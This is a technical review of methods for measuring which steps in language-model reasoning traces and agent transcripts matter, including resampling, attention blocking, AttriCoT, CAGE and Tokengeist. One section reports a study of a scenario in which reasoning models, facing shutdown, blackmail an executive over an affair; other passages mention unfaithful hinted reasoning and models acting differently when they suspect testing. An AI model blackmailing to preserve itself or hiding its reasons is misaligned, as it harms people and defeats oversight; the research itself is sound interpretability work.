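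Du and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing the whole sequence of estimates together. They assume that the chance of the outcome stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use a statistical method to find the jumps. They can then pool all the rollouts in a level stretch into one estimate, which is much more precise than an estimate from the 50 rollouts at a single step. But the method can miss a dip that lasts only a step or two.

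Another way to save computation is to predict the scores. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify important sentences without any rollouts. It reports reliable accuracy with many orders of magnitude less computation, which would make it possible to monitor traces as a model writes them. Training the probes still requires scores from resampling. The paper also argues that if activations predict importance, the measure probably reflects something real in the model's computation rather than an artefact of the method. This is only partly convincing, because a probe can also learn an artefact. For example, counterfactual scores are noisier and slightly too high for predictable sentences, and a probe could learn this bias because activations contain information about how predictable the next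 sentence is.

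## Removing a reasoning step when the model can say it again

Counterfactual importance can miss part of a step's effect because the model may bring the removed idea back later in the rollout. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measures how often removed ideas come back. It also studies two other ways that editing a single step can mislead. A model may not respond to text that it wouldn't have written itself, and an influence may spread over so many steps that no single one seems to matter.

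### Keeping an idea out of the trace

The resilience of a sentence is the number of interventions it takes before its content stays out of the trace. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Search the continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one, using the cosine similarity of their vectors.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median similarity in the data), cut just before the matching sentence and let the model continue again.
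4. Stop when no sentence passes the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

In the ticket problem, suppose the removed sentence is "Wait, there is a 10% discount." The model continues with "The total is 50. Let me reread the problem. It mentions a 10% discount." After a second cut, just before "It mentions a 10% discount," the model writes "Four tickets at $12.50, with 10% off." After a third cut, it writes "The answer is 50", and the discount doesn't return. Removing the idea took three interventions, but the published pseudocode counts how many times the idea returned, which is 2.

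The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model's tendency to restate the removed step. The search covers everything after the cut, so a longer continuation has more chances of an accidental match. Sentences about a recurring subject are also more likely to match by accident.

Macar and colleagues then calculate importance from only those rollouts in which the idea never returns. They call this counterfactual++ importance:

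counterfactual++ importance = D( p(A′ given that no later step resembles S) ‖ p(A) ),

where S is the removed step, A′ is the final answer without it and A is the final answer with it.

The reminder about the discount had a counterfactual importance of 1.25 nats, based on 60 rollouts that began with a different sentence, 14 of which ended in 45. Suppose 20 of the 60 mention the discount later and 12 of these end in 45, while only 2 of the 40 that never mention it do. Comparing this 5% with the 90% after the reminder gives 1.99 nats, so the later mentions had made the reminder look less important than it was.

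### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario that researchers at Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only an executive named Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Macar and colleagues tested two Qwen models, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1, all open reasoning models. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

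Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points between two equally likely outcomes. Inserting such sentences into traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, were more important. This difference did not show up in the ordinary counterfactual measure, where all categories had similar scores.

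The high score for planning is partly a result of how it is measured. A plan to threaten Kyle nearly describes the outcome, so a trace with nothing resembling such a plan is unlikely to end in a threat to him. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this weakness. The labelling rules would tend to raise that score, because GPT-4.1-mini had to label a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

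The comparison between categories is more informative than the exact scores. As the previous section showed, sampling noise alone adds about 0.01 nats when two sets of 100 rollouts have evenly split outcomes. Scores well below this probably come from pooled rollouts or from traces whose outcome was already nearly certain. If blackmail was nearly certain, no sentence could change its probability much.

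These results don't rule out that the models had a motive to survive. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences are rationalisations, but they call the result a null finding and don't claim it is definitive. Removing a sentence from the trace leaves the prompt unchanged, including the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. This text could lead the model to act on a motive to survive whether or not the trace mentions that motive.

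They reply that a model reasoning about a complex situation has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. This is plausible for a plan with several parts but less so for a fact as simple as an imminent shutdown. Removing the shutdown from the emails but keeping the affair would test the motive more directly. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that once these models have read the emails, writing that they want to survive makes them hardly any more likely to blackmail Kyle.

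The answer may also differ for other kinds of statement, since *Thought Branches* tested only one scenario. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on the similar question of whether a model behaves differently after writing that someone may be testing it. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such statements had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, but Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

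### Text that the model would not have written

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Early tests of reasoning traces often used off-policy edits. For example, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to traces or paraphrased them and observed how the model's predictions changed.

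Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other traces, by the same model or a different one. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning.

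Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the final rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The two kinds of sentence differed less in their immediate effects. The table shows how often an inserted sentence changed the plan within the next 128 characters, and how often it had no effect on them. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last two columns come from a separate test on mathematics problems.

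| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
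| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but had much less effect on the outcome, so the model must often have returned to its original plan later. A test that covers only the next sentence or two would not detect this. The pattern didn't hold in mathematics, where resampled sentences were the most likely to have no immediate effect and handwritten ones the least likely, although resampled sentences had a slightly higher average effect on a scale from 0 to 5.

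In their slides on *Thought Branches*, the researchers suggest that the model dismisses off-policy text as "not me" or "not relevant". Relevance is the better explanation. If a person typed exactly the sentence that the model would have sampled, the model would receive the same text and produce the same distribution of continuations. The difference must therefore come from what the sentences say and how well they fit. In one trace, the model wrote that Kyle's lover could interfere with the shutdown, and the resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," responded to that idea. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything. High probability alone isn't enough either, since an AI agent that chose its sentences using the model's log probabilities still had less effect than resampling.

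Resampling and handwritten edits measure different things, so a larger effect isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Resampling shows what happens when the model produces a certain thought itself, which is what we need to know to explain its reasoning. Handwritten edits are useful for anyone who wants to steer a model by changing its trace, since they show the effect of somebody else's changes.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that models can also recover from much cruder edits. They cut correct traces by nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text there. The edits included adding random characters, a wrong step, an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia or an invented mathematical fact. The model then generated eight continuations of each edited trace.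 On 600 competition problems that all nine models had solved, most of the eight continuations usually still reached the correct answer. Early edits did more damage, and larger models recovered better.

However, recovery took extra text, and irrelevant or false insertions sometimes made traces more than 200% longer. An edit can have an effect even when the final answer stays the same, and comparing trace lengths can show that effect.

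Paraphrasing shortened the traces and lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which help the model correct itself. Paraphrasing rewrote the whole trace up to the cut, while the other edits changed only one step, so the comparison is uneven. Still, a paraphrase isn't a neutral control when the wording itself helps the model reason.

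### An influence spread over the whole trace

Suppose a hint in the prompt raises the chance of a certain answer by 60 percentage points over a trace of 30 sentences, an average of 2 points per sentence. With 100 rollouts from each position in the trace, the margin of error for a single sentence's effect is about 14 points, so every sentence could look unimportant even though the sentences together have a large effect.

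Macar and colleagues measured such an influence with a transplant. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than 10 points. For each, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then took three steps:

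1. Keep the first i sentences of the trace.
2. Place them after the same question without the hint, as the beginning of the model's reasoning.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, record how often it gives the hinted answer, and repeat for every i.

*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post on these experiments, illustrates the calculation. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without transplanted text and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences, those sentences raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The hint is absent in both cases, so the increase comes from the hint's effect on the transplanted sentences. In the experiment, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers transplanted more sentences. They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

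The gradual rise is weaker evidence of this than it appears. The researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and in traces selected this way, the final answer tends to become more likely as the trace goes on, even without a hint. The last sentences may also state the answer. Unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would be a suitable control.

A personal blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, reports a related test on two smaller models. Transplanting the hinted traces into a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the share of hinted answers from 30% to 93%. Transplanting correct traces written without a hint raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 91%. Transplanted reasoning thus made the model more likely to give the answer it led to, whether or not a hint had shaped it. The post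 also reports that the original problem set of 47 entries contains only 38 different questions, so the results rest on somewhat fewer independent cases than the number of entries suggests.

Comparisons of hinted and unhinted text are better evidence for the nudge. "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less. The earlier post also reports that the sentences that most increased the share of hinted answers tended to be ones the hint had made more probable. A test in the same post found no evidence that reduced error correction explained the whole effect.

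The transplant also shows that removing a cause halfway through leaves some of its effect in place. When a researcher deletes the hint after eight sentences, the model continues from eight sentences that the hint influenced. To estimate the hint's full effect, the researcher has to remove it before the reasoning starts.

### Pooling similar sentences over many traces

Combining similar sentences from many traces makes weak influences easier to measure. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview an applicant for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight resumes on which the model's answers varied and paired each with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 traces for each resume and type of name, drew only one rollout from each sentence, and sorted the sentences for each resume into 32 clusters by meaning. Before clustering,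 they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words so that the same remark about different applicants could fall in the same cluster.

The effect of a cluster is the average advantage of its sentences for the answer "yes". With one rollout per point, each probability estimate is either 0 or 1. That is nearly useless for a single sentence, but the average over a large cluster is adequate. If each trace has 30 sentences, resampling 500 traces once per sentence takes 15,000 rollouts. At 100 rollouts per sentence, the same number would cover only five traces.

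Resampling also distinguishes sentences that influence the answer from those that only state it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but this sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points. The effect was positive for several resumes, which makes it more credible than a large effect for just one.

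Many other effects were only 1 or 2 points, and some are hard to believe. "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.5 points for one resume and raised it by 1.5 for another. Macar and colleagues report that remarks about overqualification discouraged interviews, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance for several resumes. These differences may be noise, or the effect may depend on what the model wrote just before. Margins of error for each cluster would help readers tell which.

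Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men. The correlation between a cluster of sentences' effect on the decision and its difference in frequency between the two groups was 0.25. A separate regression attributed 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these groups to which sentences appeared. That figure may overstate how much the reasoning caused the gap. The regression used only the presence of sentences, not their measured effects, so sentences that just announce the decision could account for part of the 77.5%.

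Other researchers have used clusters to map whole sets of traces. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents each step by a vector based on how the model's internal states for its tokens relate to one another. It groups these vectors into states and models a trace as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses this approach and interprets the states as functions such as framing the problem or verifying a result. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) instead merges steps from different traces into one cluster when their average cosine similarity is at least 0.55. Such maps can show which sequences of steps a model usually follows, but measuring whether a step in the sequence changes the answer still requires resampling.

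Merging sentences also discards some detail. A cluster might contain both "50 × 0.9 = 45" and "50 × 0.9 = 40" because they look similar. If the two are equally common, and one raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points while the other lowers it by 30, the cluster's average effect is zero. A Markov chain also loses the order of earlier steps, so it can treat checking a correct calculation and checking a wrong one as the same state with the same future. An applicant who asks why the model rejected him needs an explanation of his own trace, where a sentence's effect may have been very different from its cluster's average.

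## Mapping which step depends on which, in reasoning and in agent transcripts

A reasoning step can affect the answer indirectly, by shaping the steps that follow. To show this for a single trace, researchers fill in a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the influence of step i on a later step j. Earlier steps can't depend on later ones, so half of the matrix stays empty. Drawing an arrow for every large entry turns the matrix into a graph, which a reader can trace backwards from the answer.

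The meaning of an arrow depends on whether the matrix contains total or direct effects. Suppose a trace on the ticket problem has four steps:

1. "The total is 50."
2. "Wait, there is a 10% discount."
3. "50 × 0.9 = 45."
4. "The answer is 45."

The total effect of step 2 on step 4 includes its effect through step 3. If the model continues from a trace without the reminder, it often skips the calculation and answers 50, so the total effect is large. The direct effect is the effect of removing step 2 while keeping step 3 in the text. It is small, because the model can copy 45 from step 3. A graph of total effects therefore has an arrow from the reminder to the answer. A graph of direct effects shows the route, with one arrow from the reminder to the calculation and another from the calculation to the answer, but a reader who looks only at the arrows into the answer will miss the reminder.

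### Total effects on later sentences

Bogdan and colleagues estimate total effects from the same rollouts that they use to measure a sentence's importance for the answer. For an earlier sentence i and a later sentence j of the original trace,

importance(i → j) = P( j appears, given sentence i ) − P( j appears, given a replacement for i with a different meaning ).

Sentence j counts as appearing in a rollout if any sentence there has a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The score is positive if sentence i makes sentence j more likely and negative if it makes j less likely.

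In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The sentence giving the difference as 187 − 98 = 89 raised by 0.24 the chance that the model would write "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That remark raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would go through each step again. An earlier sentence, which added up the 4s, lowered by 0.22 the chance that the model would later check the hundreds place.

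The correct answer is 90, because 49 page numbers end in a 4 and the model had counted 48. The model checked its count for the hundreds place, which was already right. The matrix shows what prompted the model to check its work, but a person still has to read the trace to see that this check missed the error.

### Attention heads that favour a few sentences

Attention offers a cheaper way to fill in the matrix. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention between every pair of sentences. They then score each sentence by the average attention it receives from later ones, leaving out its closest neighbours. Some heads spread their attention evenly, while others concentrate on a few sentences throughout the rest of the trace. The researchers call the concentrated ones receiver heads and find them by their kurtosis:

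kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / (variance)²

Suppose one head gives nine sentences a score of 0.01 and a tenth 0.11, while another gives five sentences 0.01 and five 0.03. Both heads' scores average 0.02, but the first head's have a kurtosis of 8.1 and the second's a kurtosis of 1.

The same heads tend to have high kurtosis on different problems. Heads' kurtosis values on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their values on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. However, randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this similarity is not specific to receiver heads.

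The receiver heads attended most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations. This partly matches the ranking by counterfactual importance, but self-checking sentences scored lower on that measure. Across individual sentences, receiver-head attention had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the effect on later sentences, as estimated by resampling.

Switching heads off tested the causal role of the heads, but not of the sentences. The intact model solved 64% of 32 problems. With 512 of its 1,920 heads switched off, it solved 28% if they were receiver heads and 37% if they were other heads, mostly from the same layers. With 256 switched off, the gap was smaller, at 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others, but removing over a quarter of a model's heads can damage it in many ways.

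A sentence's position also affects its score. Attention spreads over more sentences as the trace grows, which lowers the scores of late sentences, but late sentences are also closer on average to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position explained their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

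High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence had an effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and run the model on the unchanged text. At each later token, they calculate the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence to measure the effect on that sentence, so one run with the block fills in a row of the matrix.

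This is meant to isolate direct effects. The wording of the trace stays fixed, so blocking the discount reminder can't stop the model from writing "50 × 0.9 = 45". But the result still includes some indirect influence, because the sentences in between can't attend to the blocked sentence either, and this changes their activations.

The matrix from blocking correlated positively with the one from resampling in 19 of 20 traces. The average rank correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard these as substantial, since the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. The correlations suggest that the methods have something in common, but they are too weak to confirm any particular dependency between sentences. Some of the agreement may come from distance alone, because both kinds of influence probably fade as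 sentences get further apart. Comparing pairs at equal distances would test this.

Blocking also assumes that a model still works normally when part of its text is hidden from it. The researchers acknowledge that this gives the model input unlike its training data.

### How many binary digits does hexadecimal 66666 have?

The trace about hexadecimal 66666 shows how the methods can complement one another. Resampling had identified sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, as the point where the trace turns from the wrong answer of 20 bits to the correct 19.

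Attention from the receiver heads peaked at sentences that began a calculation or stated a conclusion, and Bogdan and colleagues used these peaks to divide the trace into stages:

| Sentences | Stage |
|---|---|
| 13–19 | Set up the conversion to decimal |
| 20–33 | Calculate 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Find that this number needs 19 bits |
| 42–45 | Notice the conflict with 20 bits |
| 46–62 | Check both calculations |
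| 66 | Suggest that leading zeros don't count |

Blocking attention then revealed links between particular sentences across these stages. One chain ran from the decision to verify the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the new answer of 19 (sentence 43), and then to the question of why the two answers differ (sentence 65). Sentence 12 also had a strong link to the explanation about leading zeros (sentence 66). The decimal result (sentence 32) had links to the decision to recheck it (sentence 46) and to its confirmation (sentence 59).

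Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as a pattern of self-correction, in which two conflicting conclusions lead to a search for an explanation. This fits the transcript, but at least one link has a simpler partial explanation. Sentence 12 already mentions a leading zero, so blocking that sentence would make the same words in sentence 66 less predictable even if it had no other role. The conflict also lasted longer than it appears to in the diagram. Two sentences after the explanation, the model again calculated 5 × 4 = 20, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer was correct.

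### AttriCoT: deleting a step and rescoring the rest

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fill in the matrix without using attention. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes a unit from the prompt or the response and measures how the log probability of each later unit changes. It describes every output unit t with a linear equation:

L(t) = c(t) + Σ a(s, t) · x(s) + Σ b(r, t) · y(r) + error

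Here L(t) is the average log probability per token of unit t. x(s) is 1 if prompt unit s is present and 0 if it is missing, and y(r) is defined the same way for each earlier output unit r. The coefficients a and b are the entries of the matrix. Because every output unit has its own equation, the equations together form a structural causal model, a standard way of describing which variables influence which.

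The default version deletes one unit at a time. Each equation then has as many distinct measurements as unknowns, so its coefficients can be found by subtraction. Suppose "50 × 0.9 = 45" has an average log probability of −0.4 nats per token in the full text and −1.6 when the discount reminder is deleted. The coefficient from the reminder to the calculation is −0.4 − (−1.6) = 1.2. Linearity is an assumption only when someone adds coefficients to predict the effect of deleting several units.

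AttriCoT needs one forward pass per deletion to measure the effects on all later units, whereas resampling needs 100 rollouts per sentence. However, AttriCoT requires log probabilities for the text it supplies to the model, and it explains only the wording of the stored trace, not what the model would have written instead.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and MATH500), two sets of questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond) and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters generated the traces. Most units were paragraphs, merged where necessary so that no trace had more than 100 units.

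For each output unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those a method ranked highest, and measured how far the output unit's log probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, and higher values are better. The KL column uses the divergence measure of Bogdan and colleagues, and the last column gives the best result from asking a language model to rank the units.

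| Dataset | AttriCoT | KL divergence | Asking a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 217 | 182 | 154 |
| MATH500 | 256 | 221 | 170 |
| MMLU-Pro | 264 | 228 | 178 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 203 | 176 | 119 |
| ZebraLogic | 348 | 335 | 168 |

AttriCoT beat KL divergence in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 21%, and lost the other by 0.2%. Its lead on ZebraLogic was at most 4%. Both methods did far better than asking a model which steps depend on which, even when that model was GPT-OSS-120B, which is many times larger than the models that wrote the traces.

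The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the fall in log probability after deletions, which AttriCoT also measures for each unit separately. KL divergence instead measures changes in the probabilities of all the words the model might have written. If a deletion leaves the chosen word at a probability of 0.6 but replaces one likely alternative with another, the divergence can be large while the log probability of the text stays the same. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues also used deletion instead of attention blocking in the KL method, so the results show which measure better predicts the effect of deletion on fixed text, but not whether deleting is better than blocking.

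Deleting a sentence can also break references between sentences, as it does in a prompt. For example, without the sentence about a conflict between 19 and 20 bits, the question "So, why is there a difference?" no longer refers to anything.

Repetition lowers leave-one-out scores, and it is a more serious problem for long traces. In the hexadecimal example, sentence 33 repeats the number 419,430, which sentence 32 calculates. Wei and colleagues tried a version that also deletes random pairs of units, with as many pairs as there are units, but it improved the results by only about 1% at best. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, so this version tests only about 2% of them, and its linear equations have no term for redundancy anyway.

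In AttriCoT's matrices, a unit's influence fell quickly over the next few steps and then levelled off. The prompt's influence was highest at the start, then fell, and typically recovered somewhat in the middle or later part of the output. Wei and colleagues think models return to the question at this stage to verify an answer, but they have not yet tested this. They could do so by sorting the later units by function.

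### Carrying influence back to the prompt

A matrix of direct effects can also show which parts of the prompt influenced the answer through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz do this with CAGE, a method that can use scores from gradients, attention or ablation. For each generated sentence, CAGE sets the negative scores of earlier sentences to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt gives the price and number of tickets in sentence P1 and the discount in sentence P2. The model writes three sentences, with these invented influences:

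| Generated sentence | From P1 | From P2 | From G1 | From G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: "4 × 12.50 = 50." | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| G2: "50 × 0.9 = 45." | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| G3: "The answer is 45." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The two prompt sentences directly account for only 10% of the influence on the answer. CAGE passes the other 90% back through the generated sentences. G2 gets 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 from P1 and 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55 from P2. The answer gets 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.50 from P1 and the other 0.50 from P2.

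If A is the matrix of influences, with zeros for the missing entries, this calculation for all sentences is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The term A² adds up all routes through one intermediate sentence, A³ all routes through two, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were short mathematics problems, questions that combine several facts, and requests to repeat some of the facts in a list. They replaced sentences in the prompt with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than summing only the direct effects in all 120 comparisons, which covered five ways of computing the scores and two versions of the test.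 The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the task and model size.

They also inserted irrelevant sentences into the mathematics problems and measured the percentage of original sentences that received a fair share of the credit, defined as between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE improved this percentage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For Qwen 3 4B with ablation scores, it rose from 19% to 44%. The best result for any combination was 64%. But an equal share isn't necessarily the right target, because one sentence can matter more than another.

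CAGE requires the influences on each sentence to add up to 1, which can overstate weak influences. For example, if the model recalls a formula from its training, the sentence with the formula may depend only weakly on the prompt. CAGE scales these weak influences up so that they total 1, then passes them on to the answer. It also discards every negative influence, so it can't show that one sentence made another less likely.

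Walker and Ewetz defend both choices because negative or unscaled scores can cancel out or grow out of control as they pass through the graph. On 100 questions with ablation scores from Qwen 3 8B, the area under the probability curve (lower is better) was 0.186 with both rules, 0.214 with neither, and about 0.24 when influence wasn't passed back at all. With scores that combined attention and gradients, the rules made almost no difference. The rules are therefore useful for ablation scores. The final percentages describe how CAGE divides the credit and are not measured effects on the answer.

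### Tokengeist: tracing a claim through turns and tool calls

An AI agent works over many turns. It may ask a user for details, look up a record with a software tool, and summarise the result before acting on it. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces claims through such transcripts using a graph whose units are turns.

In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Applying an attribution method once gives the highest score to the previous turn, a booking-system message that confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The claim depends on an earlier turn, in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in the booking record, which it had found using a user ID given at the start.

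Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the attribution:

1. Score every sentence in the earlier turns for its influence on the claim. The score of a turn is that of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at any turn that the user wrote or that contains the system's instructions.
4. From a tool result, go to the agent's turn that called the tool.
5. For a turn by the agent, treat its whole text as the new target and repeat, up to eight levels deep.
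6. Remove any link whose score is less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

Tang and colleagues compute scores for whole sentences because attention to single tokens often spikes on punctuation and common words. Their comparison of unit sizes supported sentences as the default. They keep turns as the graph's units because a graph of smaller units would be larger and its scores would be harder to compare. Using turns limits precision, since an agent's turn may contain five claims, only one of which matters for the target, but Tokengeist traces the sources of all five.

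They built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in two existing sets, ConFETTI and TauBench. Language models selected the claims and drew the reference graphs. People reviewed a sample and settled the cases where the models disagreed most. The table shows results with and without repeated attribution, and its first three rows use Qwen2.5-7B. AttnTrace measures attention on random subsets of the text. The link score combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of reference links found. The source score is the share of original sources found.

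| Way of scoring | Links, ConFETTI | Links, TauBench | Sources, ConFETTI | Sources, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 40% → 73% | 21% → 55% | 35% → 94% | 16% → 89% |
| Attention with fitted head weights (AT2) | 41% → 73% | 19% → 63% | 45% → 93% | 23% → 89% |
| AttnTrace | 27% → 47% | 15% → 20% | 55% → 92% | 36% → 71% |
| Similarity of meaning | 27% → 37% | 10% → 15% | 59% → 81% | 40% → 77% |

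Repeating the attribution helped every method. The fixed rule for tool results accounted for a third to a half of the improvement in links. It added at most 4 percentage points to the sources found on TauBench, so nearly all of the gain in sources found there came from repetition. Claims with several sources remained difficult, with an average link score of about 52% even after repetition.

In the last row of the table, similarity of meaning with repetition found 77% of the sources on TauBench, even though similarity of meaning uses nothing from inside a language model. The reference graphs record where the information appears in the transcript, and a method can find it there whether or not the agent used it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a method can agree with these graphs without identifying the model's internal causes.

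This distinction matters most when one model explains another's transcript. GPT-4.1 was the agent in the TauBench conversations, but the attention scores came from small open models. These scores show where the small models find support for a claim, which may differ from what GPT-4.1 relied on. Repetition helped in much the same way when models explained transcripts they had written themselves. Those tests covered fewer claims, because many conversations no longer made sense after the model rewrote the agent's turns.

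Tokengeist doesn't expand the same turn twice, so the number of turns in the conversation limits the number of attributions. The average TauBench conversation has 27 turns. Without this limit, expanding three turns at each of eight levels could take thousands of attributions.

### Different questions about the same action

An auditor who asks why an agent cancelled a reservation may want to know which policy allowed the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) includes the question in the attribution, so the same action can have different explanations depending on the question.

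Their method uses a small open model to analyse the transcript, without access to the model behind the agent. It first describes an alternative action that leaves out whatever the auditor asked about. For the question about the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. The small model then has to choose between the real action and the alternative, and the method computes the gradient of its preference with respect to every token in the history. The score of a token i is

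w(i) = (size of the gradient at i) × exp( R(i) / τ ),

where R(i) is the cosine similarity between the token and the question, and τ controls how much this similarity matters. To score a whole step of the transcript, the method adds up its token scores and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, a compromise between a sum and an average.

For testing, Liu and colleagues made a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions. The questions ask about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the cause of a failure or the source of unsafe behaviour. Each has one correct source. The table shows how often three small models ranked this source first or in the top three, compared with the best of three ablation-based methods on the same model:

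| Small model | First: gradients and question | First: best other | Top three: gradients and question | Top three: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 38% | 45% | 71% | 62% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57% | 38% | 77% | 54% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 54% | 37% | 75% | 55% |

On Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out was better than the gradient method at ranking the right source first, but it needed about 41 forward passes per question. The gradient method needed two forward passes and one backward pass, and took 2 to 3 seconds. It is therefore better suited to making a shortlist than to naming a single source.

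The complete system accepts a step as the source if all three small models rank it first. Otherwise, another language model reads the history and chooses from the steps that at least one small model ranked in its top three. The system found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest of the large commercial models that read the whole transcript, and it was about 30% faster than the fastest of them. Some of this accuracy comes from the language model that settles disagreements, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how good the gradients are on their own.

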